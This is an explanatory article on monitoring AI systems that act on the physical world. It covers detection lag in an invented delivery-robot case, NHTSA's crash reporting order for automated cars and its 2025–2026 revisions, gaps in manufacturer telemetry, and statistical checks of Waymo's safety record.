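# Monitoring AI Systems That Act on the Physical World

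## What monitoring involves when an AI system acts on the world

Post-deployment monitoring means measuring what an AI system does, and what effects it has, once it is in real use. The practice is older than modern AI. Software companies watch their services for crashes, drug regulators collect reports of side effects, and carmakers track faults that appear only after a model has been on the road for a year. Monitoring is more important for AI because tests before release take place in controlled settings and the same system can respond differently to the same input.

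AI systems now drive cars, guide surgical tools, move robots and help run industrial plants. The main questions in monitoring them are who can see what they do once they are in use, how soon anyone notices a failure, and who then has the power to stop them.

### Physical AI systems

A physical AI system is an AI system whose outputs move a machine, change the state of equipment or directly guide an action on a person. Examples include a robot arm, software that opens a valve in a waterworks, and software that shows a surgeon where to cut.

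The term has no settled meaning, and some writers define it more narrowly. *Physical AI*, a book-length survey by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), requires a closed loop in which the system perceives physical conditions, acts on them through a physical interface, and uses the result to correct what it does next. The system doesn't need a body, so a traffic-management system that reads road detectors, changes the signal timings and measures the new flow of cars would count, but a simulator that only predicts how a glass will fall would not. The looser definition is more useful for monitoring because bad guidance can also injure people when a human carries it out. The evidence of what went wrong is then partly in the software and partly in the memory of the person who followed the guidance.

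Three things set these systems apart from a service that produces text. First, they can cause harm within seconds. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Embodied AI* that AI with a body causes immediate physical damage more easily than purely virtual AI does. Second, the harm often cannot be undone, because nobody can restore a contaminated sample or a crushed hand from a saved state, as a programmer can with a simulation. Third, the harm falls on people who never chose to use the system, such as a pedestrian in front of a self-driving car.

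That last difference is one of degree. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites research on AI incidents of all kinds, in which the people harmed were often third parties rather than users. But a bystander to a machine is in a worse position than most third parties, because they have no account or contract with the company and may not even know which company it is.

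Monitoring a machine also requires different evidence from monitoring a chatbot. A chatbot's output is the event being monitored, and the company that runs the service can keep a copy. But when a system controls a machine, its output is only a command. *Physical AI* distinguishes the action a model proposes, the command the machine applies, and the physical state that results. The same command to swing an arm is harmless in an empty room and dangerous beside a person, so even a complete log of commands can fail to show that an accident happened.

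*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), another survey, concludes that governance should shift from review after the fact toward real-time monitoring and containment, because such machines can fail in ways nobody predicted. This seems half right. Engineers build containment mostly against hazards they have thought of, so someone still has to review the other failures afterward and learn from them.

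### Five steps and four parties

Monitoring has five steps: observe, record, notify, analyse and intervene. A sensor or a person has to register the failure as it happens. A record of it has to survive, because good analysis cannot make up for a missing record. Someone has to pass the record to people who can use it, and those people have to work out what it means. Somebody then has to act, by slowing the machine, changing its software or taking it out of service.

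A useful record contains more than video. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, lists the software and model versions, the hardware configuration, the proposed and executed actions, any human interventions, and the timing of these events. Without the version numbers, investigators may never learn whether a recent update caused a fault. The survey also calls for the designers of each monitor to specify the assumption being checked, the signal that tests it, and the threshold. They should then specify the required response, its deadline, and the authority responsible for resolving the event, because otherwise the monitor only records problems.

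Four parties may perform these steps, on very different clocks. The times below are rough orders of magnitude.

| Party | What reaches it | Time scale | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine's own safety functions | Live readings from sensors and motors | Milliseconds to about a second | Slow down, brake, hold still, switch to a fallback |
| The operator | Alarms, video, staff on the spot, complaints | Seconds if someone is watching, days if someone reads the logs later | Pause or withdraw its own machines |
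| The manufacturer | Telemetry (data that machines record about themselves and send back), operators' reports, returned parts | Hours to months | Update, restrict or recall every unit |
| A public authority | Reports that the law requires, complaints, news | Days to weeks for a first report, longer for an inquiry | Order repairs or withdrawal, warn the public |

A robot can adjust its movements too quickly for people in a control room to supervise each one, so automatic protection has to respond first to collisions and loss of balance. One control system for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot described in *Physical AI*, re-estimates the body's position 500 times a second and updates the joint targets 50 times a second. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* reserves for people the questions that allow time for thought, such as whether a task is authorised or how to recover from a fault.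 Automatic protection is harder to build than an off switch, because cutting the power may make a balancing humanoid fall over or an arm drop its load.

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has names for two of these parties. The provider is the organisation that makes or supplies a system, and the deployer is the organisation that puts it to use. The maker of a hospital robot is usually its provider and the hospital its deployer. A company that builds and runs its own driverless taxis is both, so the chain has one fewer handover but also one fewer independent observer. Someone who uses a system privately is not a deployer, as Allmendinger and colleagues point out, so in a private home there may be no one in the operator's role.

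### How detection lag builds up

In an invented example, a company runs 400 delivery robots on city pavements. Each makes 25 trips a day, for a total of 10,000. On day 0 the manufacturer sends out an update that lets the robots pass closer to thin obstacles. Its engineers had lamp posts in mind, but the software also classes a blind pedestrian's white cane as a thin obstacle. A robot clips a cane on about one trip in 5,000, or about twice a day across the fleet.

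The first knock comes that afternoon. A camera captures it, but the bumper responds only to harder knocks, and the log records "delivery completed". The robot deletes its video after seven days unless the bumper is triggered. On day 3 a woman who has lost hold of her cane calls the number on a robot's lid, and the customer line staff file her call under blocked pavements. On day 24 a man falls and breaks his wrist. A passer-by calls an ambulance, and the operator's control room staff learn of the fall within the hour. The operator parks that robot but leaves the other 399 running, since a single fall looks like bad luck. On day 26 it sends the manufacturer a report. The engineers need until day 33 to reproduce the fault, partly because most of the earlier video has been deleted, and they send out a correction on day 36. The public authority receives its first report on day 41.

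Detection lag is the time between a failure and when someone who can act on it learns of it. Measured from the first contact, the lag was 24 days for the operator, 26 for the manufacturer and 41 for the authority. The robots' own safety functions never detected the failure. The call on day 3 does not count because the clerk who took it could neither recognise a software fault nor stop a robot.

Failures accumulate until the repair, so the total is the number per day multiplied by the number of days. Here that is 2 × 36, or 72 contacts. The company had heard of two of them. If the woman's call had reached an engineer on day 3 and the repair had then taken the same ten days, the total would have been 26. Two-thirds of the delay passed before anyone with the power to act knew that something was wrong, although no instrument had broken in that time.

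Real lags are hard to measure because often nobody recorded when the failure began. Allmendinger and colleagues took incidents from three public databases and compared 1,901 of them with the involved companies' filings to the US securities regulator. For 865 of those, they had no date for the start of the harm and used the incident date listed in the database instead. They estimated a median gap of 117 days between the start of a harm and its database record, with the middle half of cases ranging from 5 to 485 days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a mean reporting delay of 170 days for 75 autonomous vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies on media reports. Both figures measure delays in the public record, and the company involved may have known about the failure within minutes.

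An AI system can fail without triggering a monitoring alert. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a study of failures in the measurement of AI systems, covers 36 publicly documented incidents. In 19 of them, no alert had fired, and the problem was found through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. Infrastructure failures were noticed within minutes or hours, while the slowest class of failure took months. The sample is small and leaves out failures that an alarm caught before any outsider noticed, so the true share of failures that trigger no alert could well be lower.

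*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) reports a starker contrast. Of the incidents found through internal monitoring, 87.5% showed compliance with the EU AI Act's provisions on monitoring after release, compared with 5.3% of those that outsiders detected. This gap is less informative than it looks, because an incident caught by a company's own monitoring comes with evidence of monitoring almost by definition. The study's other main figure, that 77.1% of incidents lacked any such evidence, describes the public record, and a company may monitor well without publishing anything.

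Public authorities mostly rely on others to report incidents. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of deceptive behaviour by AI systems, says the EU AI Act sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for reporting serious incidents, and describes even these as slow. The deadlines also don't shorten the time a company takes to notice an incident.

### What to count, and against what

Of the 72 contacts in the invented case, 71 were no-harm failures, meaning dangerous or unlawful actions that happened to injure nobody and damage nothing. They matter because they come from the same fault as the broken wrist and occur much sooner. They are also easy to miss, because no ambulance comes, nobody files an insurance claim, and the machine's log may record the task as a success. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* calls this "unsafe success" and recommends that operators record such events along with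 near misses, abnormal contacts, repeated retries and human corrections.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points to government monitoring in other industries, which collects reports of medical complications, equipment malfunctions and near misses. Medicine tends to call this "adverse event reporting" and transport "incident reporting", and the rules differ in whether an event without injury must be reported. A broad rule can cause staff to miss serious events, because people who receive hundreds of trivial alerts stop reading them.

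A count of failures means little until somebody divides it by exposure, the amount of use in which the failures could have happened: miles for a car, procedures for a surgical tool, operating hours for a pump. Abraham and colleagues name three quantities that a raw count mixes together. The simplest way to write their point is as a product,

N = λ × E × p,

where N is the number of reports, λ the true rate of failure per unit of use, E the exposure and p the chance that a failure gets reported. Suppose reports about a fleet double from 10 to 20 in a year while its trips grow from one million to four million. If p has stayed the same, the rate has halved, from 10 per million trips to 5. If p has fallen by half, because journalists have lost interest in minor collisions, the rate has not changed at all. N alone cannot tell these stories apart.

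Abraham and colleagues could study autonomous vehicles in some depth because California requires companies testing them to report collisions, and the state publishes the miles they drive without a human in control. They call this a rare benchmark. US crash reports for automated cars are the fullest source of such data, but matching incidents to miles still takes work. Where nobody outside the company knows E, a clean record may as easily reflect light use, cautious operators, missing reports or luck as safe machines.

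### Watching products and watching people

Regulators call this work "surveillance." In the European Union, market surveillance authorities check products already on sale, not people. But a machine that senses its surroundings well enough to act safely also films anyone nearby.

Neuman (2026) reported such a case for the US broadcaster NPR in *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns*. In July 2026, police in San Mateo, California, detained two 15-year-olds in a driverless Waymo taxi. According to the police, the two had been drinking and firing toy guns from the car; Waymo's systems detected the behaviour, and the company disabled the vehicle and called them. In the call, the company described a firearm. Police released the teenagers to their parents, and any charges depended on the video from inside the car.

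This case involved all five steps of the chain, from the sensor to a public authority with the power to act, and the people being monitored were the passengers. Waymo's cars carry up to 29 cameras, including some that face outward, and in 2025 police in Los Angeles used footage from a passing Waymo in a hit-and-run inquiry. Bruce Schneier, a security expert whom Neuman interviewed, compared the cameras to a taxi driver's glance in the mirror and thought some supervision reasonable. Alessandro Acquisti, who studies privacy at MIT, doubted that passengers learn in full how a company will use the recordings, and pedestrians don't even get the chance to decline being recorded. *Physical AI* notes that a robot in a house may likewise observe visitors who never agreed to its presence, and the owner's consent does not cover them.

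Keeping more video makes incidents easier to investigate but reduces people's privacy. The seven-day deletion in the invented case destroyed most of the evidence about the canes, but it also prevented 400 robots from building up a permanent video record of everyone who walks through a city. *Physical AI* recommends limits on what a machine collects, who may see it and how long it is kept. A rule that saves a few seconds of video around any contact, however light, and deletes the rest would have served both purposes here, though only because the contact is easy to define in hindsight.

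### What practitioners told NIST

The broadest recent survey of the field is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), report AI 800-4 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. To learn what practitioners find difficult, the team held three online workshops in April and May 2025: one for 33 federal staff, one for 26 invited experts from outside government, and one with 157 attendees. About 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies took part. The team also reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the workshop comments by theme, and the team coded excerpts from the papers in the same way. This produced six categories of monitoring. The examples in the right-hand column apply these categories to the invented robots.

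| Category | NIST's question | For a pavement robot |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Does it keep its distance after an update? |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Does the link to the control room hold? |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to humans and high quality? | Can a pedestrian tell where it will go next? |
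| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Can a stranger take over the controls? |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Does it obey the speed limit for pavements? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Do blind people start to avoid certain streets? |

All six share difficulties like those in the story of the canes. Attendees found no trusted standards for what to measure or how, and some could not say what should happen once a monitor detects an anomaly. Companies don't share information easily because much of it is proprietary, few have an incentive to report their own incidents, and activity logs may contain personal data that they cannot lawfully share without consent. Products change faster than reviewers can follow. Monitoring costs money, and qualified staff are scarce.

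Some narrower problems affect machines directly. When a system runs partly on a device and partly on distant servers, its logs are split up and someone has to piece them together. Attendees thought that companies make too little use of the telemetry they already receive. Detecting a slow decline in performance requires reliable information about what the right answer would have been, and after release that information is often late, expensive to get or never available. Much monitoring also fails over a question one attendee raised: "If anything is found, who can act on it?"

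Rao and colleagues present all this as a record of views. They did not inspect any company's monitoring or measure how often it fails, and the number of comments on a topic shows only what people chose to talk about. Their main concern is generative AI, which produces text and images, though they consider the concepts relevant to other types. Attendees at the large workshop could register as compute providers, deployers, evaluators or academics, but there was no role for people who build machines. The six questions reflect this focus, and none is directly about whether the system has hurt anybody. Rao and colleagues treat incident monitoring as a method that serves every category, and they discuss it only briefly. That is sensible for a survey of chatbots, but it leaves a gap for anyone responsible for a robot.

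### The oversight gap

A machine can go unwatched for lack of staff, data or will, and each cause calls for a different remedy. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) provides terms that distinguish these causes. The paper is about AI that carries out AI research, but its definitions also apply to AI that acts on the physical world. It defines oversight as understanding a process and exercising informed control over it. Oversight demand is how much oversight a process needs. Oversight capacity is the ability to provide it, including expertise, human labour and monitoring tools. The oversight gap is the difference between the oversight needed and the oversight that actually takes place.

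For machines in the field, the capacity to monitor has to include access to the data and the authority to intervene. That capacity is limited if an inspector has a warrant but no logs, or if an engineer can see a fault but isn't allowed to ground the fleet.

Chan and colleagues stress that an organisation may have the means to oversee its systems and not use them, out of negligence or to save money. The robot manufacturer in the invented case had engineers who could find the fault within a week of hearing about it, but for 26 days nobody asked them to. Hiring more engineers would have changed nothing, whereas a rule that sends every complaint about physical contact to an engineer would have prevented most of the contacts. The authority could have ordered all 400 robots off the street on any of those days, but it had neither the telemetry nor a reason to ask for it. Proposals for shared records,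 identifiers and independent investigators are meant to address this separation between the party that has the data and the party that has the power to act.

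## US crash reports for automated cars

The United States has the fullest public record of crashes involving automated cars because a federal regulator makes companies report them. That regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), also sets vehicle safety standards, investigates defects and can order recalls. It first issued its Standing General Order on crash reporting in 2021. The current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025.

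Older rules gave NHTSA little information about crashes involving automated cars. According to the agency's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, carmakers already sent "early warning" reports of deaths and injuries, but only every three months, and only when somebody had made a claim or alleged a defect. The reports did not identify which cars had automation.

NHTSA uses the order to find defects, not to rank companies by safety, and it wants to learn of crashes while the evidence is still fresh. Much of what critics dislike about the data results from these priorities.

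### Which crashes companies must report

The order applies only to the 106 companies it currently names, which are carmakers, software developers, parts suppliers and fleet operators. It does not require private owners or drivers to report crashes.

The crash reports cover two kinds of technology. An automated driving system does the whole driving task within set conditions, as in a Waymo taxi. Driver assistance, such as Ford's BlueCruise or Tesla's Autopilot, steers and controls speed, but a human driver must keep watching the road. On the 0 to 5 scale engineers use, this kind of driver assistance is Level 2 and automated driving systems are Levels 3 to 5. Level 3 is a borderline case because the driver must be ready to take over when the system prompts them. A prototype counts as an automated driving system even if a safety operator sits behind the wheel.

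To decide whether to report, a company first checks whether there was a crash on a public road. The order defines a crash as a physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. The company's car can be involved without touching anything, for example if it braked so sharply that the car behind swerved into a cyclist.

The company then checks whether the automation was on at any point from 30 seconds before the impact until the crash ended. Without this window, the data would exclude crashes in which the system handed control back two seconds before the collision. A failed attempt to switch the system on also counts. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a trade group for most of the large carmakers, wants to cut the window to five seconds, the figure in an international regulation on driver assistance. At 65 miles an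 hour, a car covers over half a mile in 30 seconds and about 480 feet in five. The longer window includes some crashes that a human caused alone, but NHTSA keeps it because drivers need time to take over and may be confused about whether they or the car are in control.

The deadline depends on how bad the crash was and which kind of system was on.

| What happened | Automated driving system | Driver assistance |
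|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital for treatment, an airbag deployment, or an impact with a vulnerable road user | Five days | Five days |
| None of these, but a tow truck removed a vehicle | Five days | No report |
| Only lesser damage, probably above $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Damage of $1,000 or less, where the automated car was the only vehicle or struck something | 15th of the next month | No report |
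| Damage of $1,000 or less, where another vehicle struck the automated car | No report | No report |
| No impact | No report | No report |

A vulnerable road user is anyone outside a motor vehicle with more than three wheels, so the term includes motorcyclists as well as pedestrians. The days are calendar days, counted from when the company receives "notice" of the crash. Notice means information from any source, such as a signal from the car, a customer's complaint, a news story or a lawsuit. The company can't delay its report until it has verified the information. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations.

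Some injuries still fall outside these rules. If a driverless taxi brakes hard for a shadow and throws a passenger against the seat in front, the order requires no report, because the taxi didn't collide with anything. It also requires no report if another car bumps a stationary taxi, causes $800 of damage and leaves the passenger with a sore neck that doesn't need hospital treatment.

The larger omission is dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. Popa (2026), in *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*, described driverless cars that drove into emergency scenes and blocked ambulances. Blocking an ambulance can cause a death without any crash. Waymo's failures around school buses and freeway closures could also occur without an impact. NHTSA learned of the ambulance problem anyway and in July 2026 gave developers until the end of the month to present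 solutions. The agency also reads complaints and news coverage, and it may investigate events that involve no crash. But those sources depend on someone being present and reporting what happened, so they are a poor way to find a rare fault early.

### The move from one day to five

Before June 2025, a company had one day to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital or involved a vulnerable road user, and then had to send an update within ten days. The third amendment gave companies five days for the first report. They now must update it only if they receive materially new information on certain points, and the update is due by the 15th of the following month.

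NHTSA gave several reasons for relaxing the one-day reporting deadline. Companies had complained that it forced them to keep staff on call through weekends and holidays, and that rushing led to errors. The agency often began its follow-up several days after a report arrived. Most companies also contacted NHTSA directly after an especially serious crash, before submitting the form.

The second reason is the most persuasive, although it reflects poorly on the agency. A one-day report has little value if nobody acts on it until the fourth day. But the agency could also fix this by following up faster, especially for driverless fleets, where one software fault may be present in every car. The third reason depends on companies' goodwill. A company with something to hide is the least likely to telephone early, and it now has four more days before it must report.

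The amendment also reduced what companies report. Previously, they had to report every crash of a car with an automated driving system engaged, however slight. The new threshold excludes many cases in which somebody else bumped a parked or waiting car. NHTSA says reports of such minor bumps seldom helped its investigations. Companies no longer file duplicate reports on the same crash unless they have different information, and they no longer file a monthly statement when they have nothing to report. Dropping the monthly statement saves paperwork, but it also removes a signed record of "no crashes" that a company could be held to. Without that record, a month with no reports might mean that there were no crashes to report or that somebody forgot to send a report.

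For driver assistance, the most significant reporting requirement removed is the tow-away rule. If a car using driver assistance hits a guardrail and has to be towed, the manufacturer no longer has to report the crash unless an airbag deployed or someone was taken to hospital. In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025), Consumer Reports welcomed the survival of the order, which members of the presidential transition team had reportedly wanted to abolish. But it objected to this cut and called the amendment a missed opportunity. It said many companies had "drastically underreported" crashes and the amendment did nothing to correct that.

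### How the 2026 renewal ended

A US agency needs approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget before it collects such information from the public. The approval for the crash reports began in March 2023 and lasted three years, so NHTSA asked for comments on renewing it in March 2026. It received fourteen, four of them from the same person. Most supported another three years. *Comments of the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators* (2026) supported the renewal on behalf of the officials who license drivers and register vehicles in the United States and Canada.

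The carmakers' alliance opposed renewing NHTSA's reporting order in its current form. It wanted to end reporting for driver assistance and drop reports of minor property damage. It also argued that reporting requirements that cover so much of the market should come from a formal rule, with public consultation, rather than an order. By its figures, about half of new vehicles in the 2025 model year offered driver assistance that steers and controls speed while the driver's hands stay on the wheel. The argument for a formal rule has some force, since NHTSA designed the order when far fewer cars had the technology.

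NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the agency's reply of May 26, rejected nearly all proposed changes, whether they would reduce or expand reporting. NHTSA kept driver assistance in the order because those reports had informed many investigations. It also refused to add near misses, fleet mileage or independent checks of what companies report, mostly because of the extra burden. It left the order unchanged and asked the budget office to approve it for three more years. NHTSA needs that approval because nobody has to answer a federal information request that lacks a valid approval number.

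The order, issued in April 2025, expires after three years. NHTSA plans to turn it into a permanent regulation, which would address the alliance's procedural complaint but reopen the questions about its scope. In a July 2026 letter to Congress, quoted by Holland & Knight (2026), Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy also called for "national data-sharing initiatives" and mandatory safety management systems, which are formal processes companies use to find and control their own risks. In the same letter, he asked Congress to lift limits on the number of driverless vehicles and to override state laws. If Congress granted only these last two requests, oversight would have to depend more on the federal reports than it does now.

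### Twenty-five reports a day

For the renewal, NHTSA estimated how many reports it will receive each year.

| Type of report | Reports a year |
|---|---|
| Driver assistance, first report within five days | 3,704 |
| Automated driving, first report within five days | 2,810 |
| Automated driving, first report the next month | 2,615 |
| Updates to earlier reports | 445 |
| Total | 9,574 |

The first three rows add up to 9,129 first reports, or about 25 a day over the year. Automated driving systems account for 5,425 of them, although millions of cars have driver assistance. Companies must also report less serious crashes for automated driving systems, and a company that runs a driverless fleet usually knows when one of its cars hits something.

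NHTSA also estimated the work of reading all this. An analyst needs about 15 minutes for three-quarters of the reports and an average of two hours for the rest:

9,574 × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 2) ≈ 6,582 hours.

The estimated work would take a little over three full-time people, each paid for 2,080 hours a year, and cost about $708,000. The estimate covers only the first screening, in which an analyst decides whether a crash deserves a closer look. It excludes data requests, crash-site visits, engineering analysis and recall negotiations.

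A national regulator can afford the three analysts needed to handle the reports, but the investigations that follow take far more expertise, and NHTSA has been weaker at them. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2023 that the agency's defects office was missing its own deadlines for completing investigations. In February 2025, according to the Financial Times, dismissals across the agency fell disproportionately on its small office for vehicle automation safety. Such dismissals can leave an agency much less able to question a company's software engineers, even if it still processes every form on time.

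Companies bear a larger share of the paperwork. NHTSA estimates that they spend 19,208 hours a year on it, down from 31,319 under the previous version. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation says this is far too low, because a carmaker has to examine every crash it hears about to find the few it must report. Between 2018 and 2022, the industry filed about 18,000 crash claims and notices a year under the older early-warning rules. NHTSA allows about two hours for each report submitted and no time for crashes that a company examines and rules out, so its estimate is probably too low. The reports may still be worth the money. Even if they cost five times NHTSA's estimate of $2.4 million, the whole industry would pay about $12 million a year.

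### Crashes the manufacturer never hears about

A company's five days to report a crash start when it learns of the crash. The operator of a driverless taxi normally learns soon, because it watches its fleet and the car has many sensors. Driver assistance is mostly in private cars, and NHTSA warns on the web page where it publishes the data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, that a manufacturer may not know about a crash unless the owner contacts it. Even then, the owner may not mention that the system was on.

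Consumer Reports (2026) cites an investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal body that investigates major accidents, into two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise system. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when NTSB investigators contacted the company. Ford had a programme that collected data from its cars to evaluate how the system performed, but had not designed it to transmit crash data.

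A five-day deadline does not prevent long delays in such cases. Even if Ford had reported each crash on the day it heard about it, NHTSA would have waited two weeks for one report and a month for the other.

Tesla knows much more about its cars than most manufacturers know about theirs, but it still doesn't learn of every crash. NHTSA investigated Autopilot for almost three years and closed the case in April 2024, after Tesla had recalled about two million cars to strengthen the system's checks on driver attention. Tesla agreed to the recall but did not accept the agency's analysis. In its closing report, NHTSA gave two reasons why Tesla's crash data were incomplete. A car could send data only if it had a mobile connection and an undamaged antenna. Tesla also mostly received data on crashes that set off the airbags or other explosive restraints, and by the agency's figures, airbags deploy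 in only 18% of police-reported crashes.

That percentage doesn't mean that Tesla misses 82% of the crashes it should report, since the order doesn't cover many minor crashes. But the order does require a report when a car hits a pedestrian, and the telemetry can miss that kind of crash. A person is much lighter than a car and slows it very little, so the airbags may not go off.

In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into a different problem, late reporting by Tesla. The company had filed many reports months after the crashes, although the rules at the time required most of them within one or five days of the company learning of the crash. Tesla told the agency that the delays came from a fault in its data collection, which it had since fixed. If so, Tesla's computers already held the data but it did not reach the reporting staff in time, a problem that better sensors on the cars would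 not have solved.

The alliance thinks the definition of notice is too broad, because a rumour can trigger a duty to report, while Consumer Reports thinks it is too weak, because companies must report only what reaches them and need not look for crashes. Consumer Reports proposes requiring any manufacturer that is technically able to receive data from its cars to identify and report crashes. NHTSA answered in May 2026 that notice already includes information from any source in any form. This is true but does not address Consumer Reports' objection, because a manufacturer that never collects crash data receives no notice from its cars and breaks no rule.

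A manufacturer with good telemetry reports more crashes and so looks worse, as the agency acknowledges on its data page. Tesla's count of driver-assistance crashes is high partly for this reason, and partly because its fleet is large and its customers use the system a lot. A broad duty to monitor would raise privacy problems in private cars, and older models can't transmit anything. A narrower rule could require new cars to send one short message after a serious impact, with the time, the place and whether driver assistance was on. Under such a rule, Ford would have learned of the San Antonio crash the same day, if the car's transmitter had survived.

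The 2026 renewal did not change the definition, so Tesla and Ford can still comply fully with the order even if they don't know about some of their cars' crashes.

### What outsiders can read and check

NHTSA publishes the reports as monthly data files. It removes personal details and gives only the month of each crash. Companies may also ask it to withhold three items as confidential business information: the version of the automation, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash.

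The written account of a crash and the car's software version are close to what an outsider would most want to know. Suppose a file lists two daytime collisions between a driverless car and a cyclist at an intersection. In one, the cyclist ran a red light and hit the side of a stationary car. In the other, the car turned across the cyclist's path. Without the written accounts, the two crashes may look much the same. Without the software version, an outsider can't tell whether an update came before a run of similar crashes.

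Tesla marked the written accounts of its 2025 robotaxi crashes as confidential, while Waymo published its own. After the Washington Post sued for crash records, Tesla argued in court that year that such data should stay secret because competitors could use it to judge how each version of its hardware and software performed. That may justify withholding a version number, but it is a weaker reason to withhold the description of a collision on a public street, which any passer-by could have seen. Consumer Reports asked NHTSA to treat such details as confidential rarely, if ever. The agency replied that federal law prevents it from releasing protected information, even to state governments, and that it would keep reviewing what companies mark as confidential.

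NHTSA receives the full text, but redaction stops others from noticing what the agency has missed. Their help would be useful because NHTSA has only three people's worth of time for screening.

A crash report that seems complete can also leave out the most important fact. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, then owned by General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise's early reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. In 2024, the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

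In 2026, some commenters asked for independent verification of reports. NHTSA refused because verification would delay the first report and because it follows up on crashes that seem to warrant it. Avoiding delay is a good reason not to verify a report before it is filed, but a random sample could still be checked afterward. The agency says it already compares the reports with police records, news stories and complaints, though this works better for finding unreported crashes than for finding details left out of a report.

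### How many miles prove that a car is safe?

These reports do not give crash rates because the order does not require companies to report their mileage. In 2026, NHTSA refused to add that requirement. It described the order as an early warning, not a programme for "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and said it can ask for mileage during an investigation. The planned rules may change this. The Office of Management and Budget lists a separate NHTSA project on assessing automated driving systems, which is expected to include metrics for tracking safety outcomes.

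For a rare event such as a death, even perfect mileage data take a long time to prove anything. Suppose a fleet drives N miles without a death, and the true rate is λ deaths per mile. If deaths occur independently and at a constant rate, the probability of seeing none is

P(0) = e^(−λN).

The 95% upper bound is the highest rate at which a clean record would still have a 5% chance of happening. Setting e^(−λN) = 0.05 gives λN = ln 20 ≈ 3, and so

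λ ≈ 3/N.

Under the statistical rule of three, if a fleet drives N miles without a death, we can be 95% confident that its death rate is no higher than about 3 ÷ N per mile. The US road death rate in 2023 was 1.26 per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive about 238 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000126) without a death to show that its rate is no higher. A fleet that had driven 20 million miles without a death could rule out only rates above 15 per 100 million, about twelve times the US rate.

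Each death in a crash involving the fleet, whoever caused it, raises the number of miles required. With one death, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.74, and the fleet needs some 376 million miles. With two, it becomes about 6.30, and the fleet needs 500 million. This count includes a death in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, killing a person in another car. Counting by fault would exclude that death, but would also require someone to judge fault in the human crashes.

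The formula also assumes that the system doesn't change, but a company that needs a year or more to drive 238 million miles will change its software many times. A dangerous update in the final week would barely affect the average. The formula can therefore support a claim about a fleet's past, but finding a new fault quickly still depends on individual crash reports.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

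Injury crashes are far more common than deaths, so researchers can use them to compare automated cars with human drivers much sooner. Waymo's latest analysis, which Fortune reported in November 2026, covers more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Waymo found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the comparison drivers would have had, say, three injury crashes per million miles, they would have had 810 over 270 million miles, and an 82% reduction would leave about 146. Random variation in a count of 146 is roughly plus or minus 24, which would put the reduction between 79% and 85%. Any serious error would have to come from the comparison itself.

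Waymo's researchers described their method in earlier peer-reviewed versions of the analysis. They calculated a human crash rate from police crash records and estimates of human mileage in the areas where Waymo operates, and adjusted for Waymo's cars driving more in some parts of a city than in others. They then raised the human rate because people don't report every crash to the police, while Waymo must report its own to NHTSA. For injury crashes, they used a federal estimate that 32% are not reported to police.

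This last correction is reasonable but uncertain. It multiplies the human rate by 1 ÷ 0.68, or about 1.47. If the latest analysis uses the same correction, removing it would shrink the reduction from 82% to about 74%. If the human rate were twice too high for any reason, Waymo's cars would still have 64% fewer injury crashes. The human rate would have to be more than five times too high to erase the difference, and it is hard to see what would cause an error that large.

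A fairer criticism concerns which human drivers Waymo is compared with. The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, as well as old cars without automatic braking. That average is the right comparison for what happens when a Waymo replaces a typical trip, but a sober professional in a new car would be harder to beat. A study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo staff compared liability claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with those for human drivers. It found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury, and the gap narrowed only slightly when the comparison was with newer cars. Unlike a simple count of crashes, liability claims also take some account of fault.

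Outsiders can check part of this work. Waymo's crashes appear in NHTSA's files with written accounts, so anyone can count them and read what happened. Every crash rate also depends on mileage, which comes from Waymo and which NHTSA does not collect. Nobody has shown that the mileage is wrong, and Waymo also files mileage with California, where a false figure would carry legal risk.

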